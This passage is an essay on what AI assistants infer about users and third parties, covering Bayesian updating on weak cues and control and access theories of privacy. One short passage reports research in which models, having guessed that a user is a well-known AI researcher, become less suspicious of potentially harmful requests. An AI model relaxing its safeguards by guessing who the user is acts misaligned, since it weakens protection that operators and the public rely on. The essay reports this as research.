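# Privacy and inference: what an AI assistant should decline to deduce about people

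## How a private fact can be inferred without being disclosed

Informational privacy concerns what others come to know about a person, whether the person or a record states it or others infer it. AI assistants are built on large language models, which learn to interpret and write language from very large amounts of text. They make many such inferences, often during routine tasks. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who asks ChatGPT to help her draft a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She doesn't mention her job, her relationship with her manager or what is wrong with her, but the assistant can plausibly guess all three because its training text contains so much about how workplaces run and how employees write to their managers.

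Suppose a user's draft message to her manager apologises three times for missing one day through illness and offers to send a client's papers that evening. The apologies suggest an uneasy relationship with the manager, or perhaps a junior post. The offer suggests that she deals with clients and is well enough to work. These conclusions are uncertain, but each is more probable than it was before she typed anything. One of them concerns her health, and people usually choose whom to tell about that.

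### Inference, disclosure and memory

Disclosure happens when a person or a record states a fact and someone else receives it. Inference means reaching a conclusion about a person (the subject) that the available information does not state, usually with some probability of error. Whoever receives the conclusion is a recipient. In a fuller version of the example, Monteiro and colleagues have Alice tell the assistant that she woke up with a fever again and that she can send a client handoff tonight. Those are disclosures. Their software then inferred two things she had not stated. It concluded with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while sick, and it also concluded that she may have an ongoing health problem, presumably because of the word "again".

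For an assistant, memory means storing what a user said, word for word or in paraphrase, for use in later conversations. Monteiro and colleagues describe the relation between memory and inference as two hops, the first extracting stated facts from the messages and the second deriving conclusions from those facts. If Alice says she had a fever on Tuesday, the stored remark is a memory, but "Alice may have a chronic illness" is an inference, even if the software keeps both in the same list. Deleting the remark may not delete what the system has already concluded from it, and a user who remembers what she typed may not know what can be inferred from it.

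Some inferences are nearly certain. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) imagines a man who tells a doctor over the phone that he is on dialysis. The doctor knows that people go on dialysis because their kidneys do not work properly, and infers that this is true of the man. The man does not realise that this follows from what he said, and would prefer the doctor not to know. In another of Mainz's cases, a man tells his neighbour, a data scientist, the technical details of his pickup truck. The neighbour finds in public data that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and concludes that this owner very likely does too. Most of what an assistant could infer about Alice resembles the truck case, because it applies a pattern in a population to one person.

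### How weak cues add up

The arithmetic behind such a conclusion is Bayes's rule, the theorem that gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 2 to 98. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of course notes from MIT, give the rule in this form:

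posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The probability that the claim is true equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

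Suppose 2% of a group of shoppers are pregnant, and pregnant shoppers are ten times as likely as the others to buy a certain unscented lotion. The prior odds of pregnancy are 2/98, or about 0.020. Buying the lotion multiplies those odds by ten, to 0.204, which raises the probability from 2% to about 17% (0.204 divided by 1.204). A second purchase that is equally strong evidence and independent of the lotion multiplies the odds by ten again, to 2.04, a probability of about 67%. A third such purchase would raise it to about 95%.

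For example, the group might have 20,000 members, 400 of them pregnant. If half of the pregnant members and 5% of everyone else buy the lotion, the buyers are 200 pregnant members and 980 others, so 17% of buyers are pregnant. If the other product sells in the same proportions among those buyers, 100 pregnant members and 49 others buy both, so 67% of the people who buy both are pregnant.

Innocuous cues multiply each other's weight as evidence when they are combined. A bottle of lotion doesn't look like medical information, and someone who checked each purchase separately would find nothing private. Details in a conversation can combine in the same way. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation.

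Orloff and Bloom point out, though, that the multiplication works only when the cues are conditionally independent, which here means independent among pregnant shoppers and also among everyone else. Many shoppers who buy unscented lotion also buy unscented soap because perfume irritates their skin. If every buyer of the lotion also bought the soap, the soap would add no information and the probability would stay at 17%. Someone who counted the soap as new evidence would badly overestimate the probability, at 67%.

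Even a correct calculation can still be wrong about an individual. Of the 149 shoppers who bought both products, 49 are not pregnant, and these purchases don't distinguish them from the 100 who are. The two cues also miss 300 of the 400 pregnant shoppers. The result depends heavily on how common the condition is to begin with. Orloff and Bloom use the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue that affects about one person in 15,000. In their example, certain eye problems are ten times as common among people with the syndrome, the same ratio as for the lotion and pregnancy, yet a person with those eye problems has only about a 0.07% chance of having it. Adding another sign that is nine times as common raises the chance to about 0.6%. A conclusion can be very improbable despite strong evidence, so a reasoner who notices the match but forgets how rare the condition is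 will confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

### Five stages of an inference

Drawing a conclusion about a person, keeping it, stating it, acting on it and passing it on are separate stages that raise different questions about privacy. If the assistant concludes that Alice may have an ongoing illness, it could drop the matter once the email is finished, or keep a note in her profile. It could state the conclusion by asking in the next conversation how her treatment is going. It could act on it without mentioning it, by steering her towards less demanding jobs when she asks for career advice. The company that runs the assistant could pass the conclusion on to an advertiser. Monteiro and colleagues use a coarser division into generation, retention and transmission. The users in their study, who saw inferences from their own chats, minded the platform's own use of those inferences much less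 than use by advertisers.

An assistant can infer who a user is and act on that inference without telling them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that leading models can identify some authors from their writing style alone, and that a model can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the apparent user is a well-known AI researcher.

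An assistant can also reveal a conclusion by acting on it. If it orders lunch for a team meeting and leaves out the wine and soft cheese because it has concluded that one member is pregnant, her colleagues may draw the same conclusion. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which an outsider with no access to an assistant's stored records could recover information about its user from the choices that the information affected. Weakening the effect of the stored information made recovery harder, but it could also remove the personalisation the information was stored to provide.

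Drawing an inference is the awkward stage for a language model, because understanding a request already involves inferring things about the person who makes it. A retailer can decide not to build a pregnancy score, but an assistant can't simply stop making inferences. Language in general depends on them. Pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, deals with reasoning that goes beyond the meanings of the words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among its concerns who the speaker is and what the speaker intends. In the short version of the example, Alice asks for sick leave without saying that she is unwell. She expects the assistant to infer it, and the email would be useless if it didn't. She does not expect it to infer that she is afraid of her manager, but both conclusions come from the same reading of her request.

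Developers want assistants to be good at this kind of inference. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests whether assistants can meet "requirements that users expect but never explicitly state". In one example, a user asks for Do Not Disturb to be turned on during a medical appointment. Silencing everything would be a poor answer, since the user may still need calls from emergency contacts. The assistant has to consider the appointment, which is a kind of health information, and reason about what someone in that position would want.

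Models also infer things about users that no task requires. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran thousands of simulated conversations with three language models and examined the models' internal activity for signs of the user's age, gender, race and social class. When a simulated user disclosed none of these but mentioned foods, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to a group, the model's internal representation of the user shifted towards that group. For some groups, this happened even when the user had already stated a different identity. For example, a model could still represent a user as a woman after he had said he was a man and then asked about clothing design.

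It is hard to tell whether internal activity of this kind amounts to a conclusion. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read an attribute off the model's internal numbers. Chen and colleagues (2024) built probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from one model with 94 to 98% accuracy. This could mean that the model represents these attributes of its user. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier did almost as well using only words and short strings of letters from the same conversations, without a language model. The probes may therefore have picked up cues already in the text, whether or not the model had inferred anything from them.

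In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that a model infers facts about its user. They condensed the model's guesses about the user into a short list of numbers, then altered the list and watched the answers change. For example, when they lowered the guessed income from middle to low, the model suggested cheaper travel options, although the conversation was the same. They obtained the guesses by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user, so the questioning may have shaped some of them. Still, because altering a guess changed the advice, the guess was more than a cue in the text. An assistant therefore could not obey an instruction to draw no inferences about users and still be useful. A workable restriction has to rule out particular conclusions or limit what the assistant does with them.

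### Whose privacy, and privacy in what sense

Alice is both the user and the subject. She chose to start the conversation, benefits from it, and can correct the assistant if it states a mistaken conclusion. But an assistant might also conclude from the same draft that her manager bullies staff. The manager is a third party (neither the user nor the assistant's developer or operator) who has not agreed to this and will probably never hear of it. An assistant can also infer things about third parties nobody has mentioned. For example, a user who describes her own hereditary disease also reveals something about her brother's chances of having it.

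The user also becomes the recipient when they list a colleague's recent habits (no wine at the office party, several morning appointments) and ask the assistant what is going on. By answering, the assistant would tell the user a sensitive attribute of the colleague, which is a kind of fact that people widely treat as private, such as health, religion, sexual orientation or financial distress.

Philosophers distinguish the condition of privacy, which a person can have more or less of, from the right to privacy, which others can respect or violate. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, illustrate the difference with a woman who invites strangers to observe her at home. She has less privacy while they are there, but they have not violated her right to it, since she asked them in. Inference can also reduce a person's privacy without violating her right to it. Mainz argues that anyone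 who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating the subject's right to privacy, but allows that the inference may diminish her privacy in a purely descriptive sense. The distinction is still needed if one rejects that argument. When an assistant has inferred more about Alice than she told it, she has less privacy, but showing that she has been wronged takes a further argument.

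The right form for that argument depends on what privacy is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* covers the three theories that matter most for inferred facts. Control theories hold that privacy, or the right to it, consists in having a say over information about oneself. Access theories hold that a person loses privacy only when someone actually obtains the information. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is information flowing in line with the legitimate norms of its social setting. For example, it may be proper for Alice's doctor to learn that she has a fever but improper for an advertiser to learn it.

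## Control theories: a say over what others learn about you

A woman writes in her diary that she has fallen in love, and her housemate reads it over her shoulder. She has lost control over who knows about her feelings, and she has lost some privacy. In *Three Control Views on Privacy*, Menges uses this case to explain the appeal of control theories, which treat the two losses as the same thing.

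In 1967, the legal scholar Alan Westin gave the classic definition of privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions to decide "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. A year later, Charles Fried, a philosopher of law, called it "control over knowledge about oneself" and added that a person with privacy is "able to grant or deny access to others". Rickless (2007), in *The right to privacy unveiled*, suggests that control theorists may be the majority of those who think privacy is a distinct right.

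The best argument for control theories comes from the philosopher James Rachels, who argued in 1975 that we could not maintain the variety of relationships we want without control over who has access to us. People behave differently with a sister, a doctor and an employer, partly because of what each of them knows. A woman can't choose whom to be close to if she can't decide who learns of her miscarriage.

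Westin and Fried were defining privacy itself, but Adam Moore and Andrei Marmor write about the right to it. For Moore it is a right "to control access to and uses of" places, bodies and personal information. Marmor describes a more modest right, which protects an interest in "a reasonable measure of control over ways in which we present ourselves to others". Someone violates this right by manipulating a person's surroundings, without adequate justification, in a way that significantly reduces her control over what she reveals. A neighbour who happens to see her come home late does not violate it, because the neighbour has not manipulated her surroundings.

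### What kind of control

These definitions leave the word "control" vague. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguish three meanings. A person has positive control if she can give someone access to the information. She has republican control if nobody else can get access to it. She has negative control if she can stop someone who tries to access it.

They think only negative control can explain violations of the right to privacy. Suppose Smith starts telling a co-worker, Jones, about his sex life, and Jones puts his fingers in his ears. Smith has lost positive control, but it would be absurd to accuse Jones of violating Smith's privacy. Republican control is also too demanding, because a neighbour would destroy it merely by inventing a device that sees through walls. By their final definition, an agent violates a person's right to privacy if and only if that person involuntarily loses negative control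 over access to personal information because of something the agent did and is responsible for. The responsibility condition excludes accidents, such as a gust of wind that knocks down a couple's front door and carries their quarrel across the street.

Menges objects to a different assumption, that control means having a choice. If a housemate hacks your email provider so that your messages arrive as unreadable code, you can't tell your friends abroad that you are in love. You have lost a choice about who knows, but nobody has learned anything, so it seems wrong to say that you have lost privacy.

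Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, proposes source control instead. A person has privacy with regard to a piece of information if and only if, if it flows to others at all, she is the right kind of source of that flow. The idea comes from debates about free will. In John Locke's example, a man happily stays in a room with good company, unaware that the door is locked. He stays of his own accord, even though he couldn't have left.

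The 2020 paper leaves open what makes someone the right kind of source. Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, answers that other people owe it to a person not to make personal information about her flow unless the flow expresses her "deep self" and does not conflict with it. Her deep self is the set of her stable desires for things she wants for their own sake. Menges doesn't require her to reflect on these desires, because small children have a right to privacy too and don't reflect on theirs. The obligation is *pro tanto*, meaning that weightier reasons can override it.

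### The unread diary and the shared secret

One kind of case that critics use to test control theories is the threatened-loss case, in which someone could obtain private information but doesn't. The philosopher Kevin Macnish imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find that a stranger has looked after it without opening it. He had no control over the diary during that time, but access theorists conclude that he lost no privacy because nobody read it. Bulk surveillance is similar when an agency stores data that no one looks at, and Menges, in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, treats it as a threatened-loss case on a gigantic scale.

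Taken literally, Fried's definition implies that the diary's owner lost privacy, because he could not deny the stranger access. In 1992, Julie Inness proposed an account that avoids this conclusion. On her account, people keep control as long as they can probably regulate the outcome without "emergency maneuvers", such as hiding under the bed from a peeping Tom. Marmor's definition also supports the critics' verdict, since the stranger manipulated nothing, and so does source control, because the diary's contents did not reach anyone.

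Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also find no violation, because the stranger did not try to read the diary. Menges replies that people can lack an ability before anyone tests it. If someone slips a truth drug into your drink, you can't keep your secrets, even if nobody has asked you a question yet. In *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End* (2021), Mainz and Uhrenfeldt sketch a revised definition, on which a person has negative control whenever nobody attempts to get access. This definition supports their verdict on the diary, but it also implies that the drugged person is in control until someone asks a question, and it is hard to see what that person controls. Mainz goes further in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, arguing that negative control turns the control theory into its rival, the access theory.

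In the opposite case, voluntary divulgence, a woman freely tells a friend about her health problems. Critics think she obviously has less privacy afterwards, but control theories seem to imply that she has just as much, since she was exercising control when she spoke. Menges accepts this implication for both choice and source control. On this view, the woman has let her friend into her private life without losing any privacy, though she has put her future privacy at risk because the friend can repeat what she said. If she had spoken because of a drug, or posted the news on a website she did not understand, she would have lost privacy at once.

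Mainz and Uhrenfeldt have a simpler answer. They think having privacy depends on access, and only the right to privacy depends on control, much as a thief can possess a car that someone else has the right to. The woman has less privacy now that her friend knows, but nobody has violated her right, because she shared the information voluntarily. This answer seems better because it doesn't require denying that her privacy has changed.

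### Control over a conclusion

A stored conversation resembles the unread diary if a system could infer an illness from it but hasn't done so. Control theories have more difficulty once the system draws the inference. When Alice mentioned having a fever again, Monteiro and colleagues' software inferred that she may have an ongoing health problem. She chose to mention the fever, but she didn't realise that her words pointed to an ongoing problem, so she didn't choose to reveal one.

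On Marmor's account, a person normally has good reason to assume that doing one thing reveals a particular fact to a particular audience, and she can decide what to do on that basis. Alice assumed that mentioning a fever would reveal only a fever. If it also reveals a chronic illness, she based her decision on a false assumption. But once everyone expects machines to draw such conclusions, Alice no longer has good reason to assume that she is revealing only a fever. On this account, her complaint then becomes weaker, even though she has no more control than before.

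The answer is less clear under negative control. Alice could have prevented the inference by leaving out the word "again", had she known. But Mainz and Uhrenfeldt concede that an unused ability to prevent access does not excuse the intruder. Their critics, Lauritz Munch and Björn Lundgren, illustrate this with wiretaps. In Munch's example, a man could block his neighbour's wiretap by pushing a button but doesn't, and the neighbour still violates his right. An advertiser that runs a model over people's messages to find out who is pregnant seems similar, because it attempts to learn something about them and they don't stop it. The attempt might be a violation even if it failed, since Mainz and Uhrenfeldt also find a violation when a wiretap picks up nothing because the victim is away on holiday.

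An assistant that notices the word "again" while drafting an email is not obviously attempting anything. It is closer to another of their characters, a pedestrian who picks up a diary blown open by the wind and can't avoid reading some of it. They find no violation in that case. The comparison is imperfect because a developer decides what the assistant records, while the pedestrian did not arrange for the diary to blow open.

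Source control fits Alice's case best. Menges discusses a couple who accidentally leave a webcam streaming. They cause the information to flow, but not because they want anyone to have it, so they lose privacy. Alice likewise caused the conclusion without wanting anyone to reach it. The theory also covers facts the subject doesn't know. Menges concludes that if someone is unaware of a heritage that would expose him to discrimination, a person who discovers it and tells others infringes his right. The same reasoning would apply to an illness that an assistant detects before any doctor does.

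It is less clear that anything has "flowed" when software infers that Alice is ill. In *Three Control Views on Privacy*, data flow once they move away from their source, whether or not anyone receives them. But the information about Alice's illness never left her as data, because the software constructed it. The 2024 paper's description is more suitable. It says that reading an email makes information flow because the information goes from being unknown to being known. That raises the question of whether software can know things. Sattlecker (2022), in *Taking Diaries and Analyzing Every Word*, argues that when people rely on machines for their tasks, the machines become part of an extended agent, so a company can have access to information that none of its employees has seen.

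Moore's theory avoids the question, but it could set a standard that is very hard for an assistant to meet. Moore imagines someone who looks into a safe with an X-ray device and, having no short-term memory, immediately forgets what was there. Moore thinks this still violates the owner's right, because the person crossed a boundary without justification. If an inference crosses the same boundary, an assistant would need a justification for every sensitive conclusion, including those it discards when the email is finished, and a language model can't avoid making inferences about its users.

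A conclusion can also be false. If Alice has no ongoing illness, no information about one has flowed, so source control has nothing to protect. She would still have good reason to mind if her employer believed she was ill. The interest in self-presentation that Marmor describes covers false conclusions as well as true ones. Susser, in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, agrees with control theorists that people value privacy because they value having agency over how others know them, but thinks they misunderstand how people exercise it. People also try to influence how others interpret information those others already have. Alice can do this with her manager by explaining that it was just a second cold, but she can't respond to a conclusion she doesn't know about.

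Some conclusions about a person don't depend on anything that person said. *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer* (Mainz, 2021) gives the example of Facebook inferring your politics after learning who your friends are and what their politics are. You had no say in whether Facebook learned those facts. Giving you one would mean letting you stop your friends from disclosing their own politics, which would take away their control over information about themselves. *Privacy Self-Management and the Issue of Privacy Externalities* (de Brouwer, 2019) uses the economic term "externalities" for the effects of one person's privacy decisions on other people.

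Mainz thinks Facebook does not violate your right here if it obtained its information legitimately. This is hard to reconcile with negative control, which Mainz also defends, because Facebook tries to learn your politics and you can't prevent it. One could reconcile them by denying that inferring information is a way of accessing it, but then negative control would no longer protect anyone against inference.

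You could not veto the conclusions other people draw about you without controlling their thoughts. If you don't want a dinner guest to notice that you aren't drinking, you can only hide it. The same is true of an assistant while it is reading a message. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models infer gender or class from the foods and hobbies a user mentions, so a cautious user would have to leave out much of ordinary life. Inness would call that an emergency manoeuvre, and in her view a person who must resort to one has already lost control. But an assistant's developer can restrict what it records and uses afterwards, which nobody can do with a dinner guest.

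### Consent to conclusions nobody can foresee

People can waive a right by consenting, and Menges sets a low bar for consent. Someone who permits a kiss waives her right not to be kissed, even if she wants it only for a moment, as long as she knows what is going on and is not drunk or manipulated. Alice knew she was mentioning a fever, but she didn't know that anyone could infer a chronic illness from it, so she can't have consented to that inference. The developer may not have known either. What a system can infer from a message depends on its other data and how capable it is, so future systems may draw conclusions from today's messages that nobody can draw now.

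A user's general consent to whatever the system infers could be valid if, for instance, it covered only conclusions that help with the present task and that nobody else receives. Patients agree to exploratory surgery on similar terms. They don't know what the surgeon will find, but they know why the surgeon is looking and who will hear the result. A user who consents to any conclusion, for any purpose, knows too little about what she is agreeing to.

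Being able to choose who gets your information may not give you enough control over it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt imagine a country whose law forces everyone, at age 20, to give very personal information to one of 50 companies. Sarah can choose the company, but the law still violates her right to privacy because she can't refuse them all. No law forces anyone to use an AI assistant, but if every assistant on the market profiles its users, someone whose job requires one is in a similar position.

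Managing one's own privacy online is also too demanding for most people, and De Brouwer cites strong evidence for this. IAI's *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control* quotes Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg saying that people want "control over what they share and what they don't". Even if a company provided that control perfectly, it would not cover Alice's illness, because she never shared it.

### Control after the conclusion

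A control theorist can reply that the user should get her say later. She might not foresee a conclusion, but once it exists the system can show it to her, and she can correct it, delete it or restrict its use. The law implements control through fair information practices, a set of rules that typically includes rights to see and correct one's records. Control after the fact also fits the original theory, since Moore's definition included control over uses from the start. *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (Birnhack, 2024) concedes that people have little control in practice, especially against companies whose business depends on data, but still defends the theory.

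These rights differ in how much control they give. Seeing a conclusion gives a person no control over it, but she can't use the other rights without seeing it. Correction helps only if the conclusion is wrong, and it can require her to reveal more about herself. To correct the note that she may be chronically ill, Alice has to tell the company something about her health. Deletion also works for true conclusions, but if the system still has the messages, it can draw the same conclusion again. An effective right to delete a conclusion must therefore include a right to stop the system from drawing it again.

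Restriction comes closest to what Westin and Fried had in mind. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt point out that a person can lose negative control with regard to some agents but not others. Alice may have lost it with regard to the company that runs her assistant, but if she can stop the company from telling advertisers or her employer about her illness, she still has control, in the theory's full sense, over whether they learn of it. With regard to the company, deletion is a remedy for a loss that has already happened. Source control has the same implication, because she can become the right kind of source for later flows but was not the source of the original one.

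People must also be able to use the later rights before a conclusion affects them. An assistant that concludes Alice is ill may steer her towards less demanding jobs in its next sentence, before she can object. Control therefore requires the assistant to ask her before it keeps, acts on or passes on a conclusion she would not expect, rather than rely on a settings page she may never open.

### The user and the absent third party

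Source control gives an assistant a reason to treat two conclusions about Alice differently, even when it draws both from the same request. Menges argues that he may tell his three-year-old daughter's grandfather that she has chickenpox, because she loves it when her grandfather nurses her, although she has never reflected on this wish. The conclusion that Alice is unwell similarly serves her wish for sick leave, but the conclusion that she is afraid of her manager does not. The assistant may be unable to avoid inferring her fear, but it can leave it out of her profile and the email. It can also raise it with Alice. She might find that unwelcome, but none of these definitions counts it as a loss of privacy, because nobody else learns anything.

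When a user asks why a colleague has stopped drinking and keeps having morning appointments, the assistant can't ask the colleague what they want others to know. Choice theories offer little here beyond the observation that the colleague has made no choice. Menges's rule for people whose wishes are unknown is that if it matters to someone in their circumstances to be the source of a piece of information, others should not let it flow without sufficient reason to believe that the person would want them to. His example is a friend's homosexuality in a homophobic society.

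Pregnancy qualifies even when nobody would discriminate. Menges imagines a pregnant woman, Xenia, who wants to tell her close relatives herself, but her brother phones their parents first. The parents learn exactly what she would have told them, but she has lost the chance to tell them herself. By this rule, the assistant should not suggest to the user that the colleague is pregnant. People usually want to announce a pregnancy themselves, so the assistant doesn't need to investigate what this colleague wants, which would only mean more inferences about her.

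The rule has less plausible results when the subject has done something wrong. If Alice describes how her manager treats the staff and asks whether it is bullying, the manager would presumably prefer that nobody conclude that it is. The obligation is only *pro tanto*, so Alice's need for advice can outweigh it, and surely does. But the theory doesn't explain how to weigh her interests against the manager's. The legal philosopher Anita Allen objected in 1999 that insisting on individual control over personal data is wrong in many areas of policy, and an assistant that gave every absent person a veto would often be wrong for the same reason.

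## Access theories: privacy is lost when someone comes to know

In 1975, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents an X-ray device for looking through walls. Once the device exists, you can no longer control who sees you by going home and closing the doors. But Thomson thought the neighbour violates your right to privacy only by pointing the device at your house, because the right protects you against "the actual looking". She thought spies violate the right whichever sense they use, as when a blind spy listens to you or a deaf spy reads your papers.

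*The right to privacy unveiled* explains that Thomson regarded the right to privacy as nothing more than a cluster of property rights and rights over one's own person. Access theorists make a similar claim about privacy itself. *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy* uses a version in which a person has privacy with regard to a personal fact and another individual if and only if that individual does not actually access the fact.

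### The case against control

Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, supports the access view by varying the story of the diary in the coffee shop. Suppose the owner is a public figure with something to hide. If a stranger reads the diary out of curiosity and keeps quiet, the owner loses some privacy and nothing else. A stranger who hasn't opened it might see the look on the owner's face, guess that the diary contains a scandal, and demand £100,000 not to talk to the press. The threat to the owner is the same as if the blackmailer had read every page, although nobody has learned anything. The owner loses control of the diary in every version, but loses privacy only when the stranger reads it.

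Macnish thinks the blackmailer who hasn't read the diary does more harm than the reader who keeps quiet. The access view therefore doesn't excuse governments that collect people's emails in bulk without reading them. On this view, they may do serious harm even though no one loses privacy.

Björn Lundgren argued in 2020 that control theories face a dilemma. Suppose a woman tells a friend about her illness. If she keeps control, the theory can't explain why she has less privacy. If she loses control because the friend can now repeat the news, then the owner of the unread diary has lost control too, and the theory implies a loss of privacy even though nobody has read the diary. Menges's source control is an attempt to escape this dilemma.

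Mainz defends the access theory indirectly, by building the best available control theory and comparing the two. This control theory is about negative control, the ability to stop someone who tries to get access. People lose negative control over information only when someone tries to get it and succeeds, or when they voluntarily let someone have it. In both cases, the other person ends up with the information. The access theory therefore implies a loss of privacy whenever this control theory does, and an access theorist can say that access explains the loss.

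Suppose a neighbour tries to listen through a wiretap on the phone of a man who is away on holiday. This looks like an exception, because the man does nothing to stop the neighbour. Mainz answers that the neighbour has at most attempted to violate the man's right, and that the man has lost no privacy. This seems correct, but the argument doesn't prove that access is the better explanation, because if two theories agree about every case, the cases can't show which theory explains them. The access theory has the advantage of being simpler.

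### Why unread data still worries people

Access theorists need to explain why people mind when a stranger or a government takes their information but never looks at it. Macnish's answer is partly about risk. While a diary is in its owner's hands, the owner decides whether to reveal its contents and would suffer if they got out. Once a stranger has it, the stranger decides and could be paid by a newspaper for the contents, while the owner would still be the one to suffer. An owner who can't find out whether the stranger has read the diary is wise to act as if the stranger has. People who fear their government may stop protesting for the same reason.

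Lundgren (2021), in *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, shows how access theorists could build risk into the right to privacy. Suppose a guard controls a hatch in the door of a prison cell but never opens it. Many people feel that the hatch still violates the prisoner's right. An access theorist can agree by holding that the right also forbids putting a person's private matters at substantial risk of access. Someone who breaks the security of a cloud service, so that anyone can read your files, would then violate your right even if nobody ever reads them. Lundgren leaves open whether access theorists should make this change, and is wary of extending it to a dummy hatch that nobody can open, because that would confuse having privacy with knowing that one has it.

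Risk doesn't cover every case, however. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch describes a woman, Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she draws only false conclusions. She has almost no chance of learning anything true, yet she seems to violate Linda's right. Munch proposes that every violation of the right is an instance of inquiry, in which someone wants the answer to a question and takes steps towards it. A man who hides a camera in another man's house has started to inquire even if he never watches the footage. Buying an X-ray device to spy on someone is not yet inquiry, so Munch can accept Thomson's verdict about the neighbour.

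When an assistant reads Alice's message to draft her email, neither it nor its developer is trying to find out whether she has a chronic illness. But a developer who searches stored conversations for users with chronic illnesses is inquiring into their health, even if nobody opens the results. Munch also allows for careless violations, in which someone takes the steps of an inquiry without meaning to find anything out, so a developer could not excuse indiscriminate profiling by saying that nobody wanted the answers.

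### Learning by deduction

Inference fits the access view easily, because someone who deduces a fact comes to know it. The doctor who infers kidney failure from dialysis knows about the patient's kidneys, whether or not the patient saw the connection. An access theorist doesn't have to ask the questions that made inferred facts difficult for control theorists: whether the patient chose to reveal his condition, whether he could have prevented the doctor from learning of it, and whether any information flowed from him to the doctor.

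The access view also implies that a company can reduce someone's privacy without collecting anything new. If it has held a woman's messages for a year and infers today that she is pregnant, she loses privacy today. The company might still deny that it violated her right to privacy, and Mainz would agree if it obtained the messages legitimately. Thomson held that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". On that view, the woman could object only to how the company found out or what it does next.

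### How sure must the other person be?

Access theorists disagree about what counts as access. On David Matheson's definition, you have privacy about a fact with regard to another person if and only if that person does not know it. Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, objects that privacy comes in degrees. Blaauw treats privacy as a relation between a person, a set of truths about that person and an audience. For example, John's time in prison may be private with regard to his new friends but not his old ones. John has less privacy the more such facts others learn, the more people learn them, and the better their grounds for believing them. A justified true belief takes away some of his privacy, and certainty takes away all of it.

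An example from Don Fallis shows why knowledge is too strict a requirement. Bill tells a secret to a compulsive liar, who for once passes it on truthfully to John. John doesn't know the secret, because his source is so unreliable, but Bill has less privacy than before. But Blaauw thinks I lose no privacy if you believe that I killed my cat and are right by pure chance. *The Epistemology of Privacy* (2025) similarly holds that a loss of privacy requires a true belief with some epistemic merit, such as a justification. An assistant that sometimes invents details about people resembles the liar. When one of its inventions happens to be true, the subject loses some privacy if the user has any good reason to believe it.

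The choice of standard matters a great deal for statistical inference. In the example of the shoppers, three purchases raised the probability of pregnancy to 95%. Many philosophers deny that odds alone can give anyone knowledge. For example, someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million does not know before the draw that it will lose. If these philosophers are right, Matheson's definition has the implausible result that a retailer could compile a list of women, 95% of them pregnant, without reducing anyone's privacy.

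Justified high confidence is a better standard, but a retailer could stop just below any threshold and still profit, since a 67% probability is enough to make a mailing worthwhile. One could avoid a threshold by extending Blaauw's degrees to confidence short of belief. A pregnant shopper would then lose a little privacy when she bought her first bottle of lotion, and also whenever anyone noticed almost anything about her. This is acceptable if small losses give other people little or no reason to hold back.

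### False conclusions

The retailer's software treats all 149 shoppers who bought both products alike, but most access theorists would say that only the 100 who were pregnant can have lost privacy about a pregnancy. Blaauw argues that people can't have privacy about falsehoods. Suppose John's mother falsely told him that his father is a convicted murderer, and John hides this from other people. On Blaauw's view, John only thinks he has something private to hide.

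In a case from Klemens Kappel, a man breaks into his neighbour Adam's house and reads a letter in German. His German is poor, and he wrongly concludes that Adam belongs to a neo-Nazi party. Kappel thinks the intruder has wronged Adam with regard to privacy but has not reduced Adam's privacy. *Can Privacy Be Diminished by Falsehoods?* argues that defamation can't explain the wrong in cases like this, because the intruder hasn't told anyone. It suggests either treating the intrusion as an attempted violation of privacy or relaxing the requirement that the belief be true.

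Treating it as an attempt works well for the 49 shoppers who were not pregnant, if the retailer was trying to find out who was. They may also have lost some privacy in the strict sense. If the software records a 67% chance of pregnancy for each of the 149 shoppers, that figure may correctly state the evidence, and it gives the retailer better grounds for guessing about each of them than it had before.

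In practice, an assistant can't be cautious only about its true conclusions, because it doesn't know which ones are true. It has to treat the 49 and the 100 the same way.

### Can a machine come to know something?

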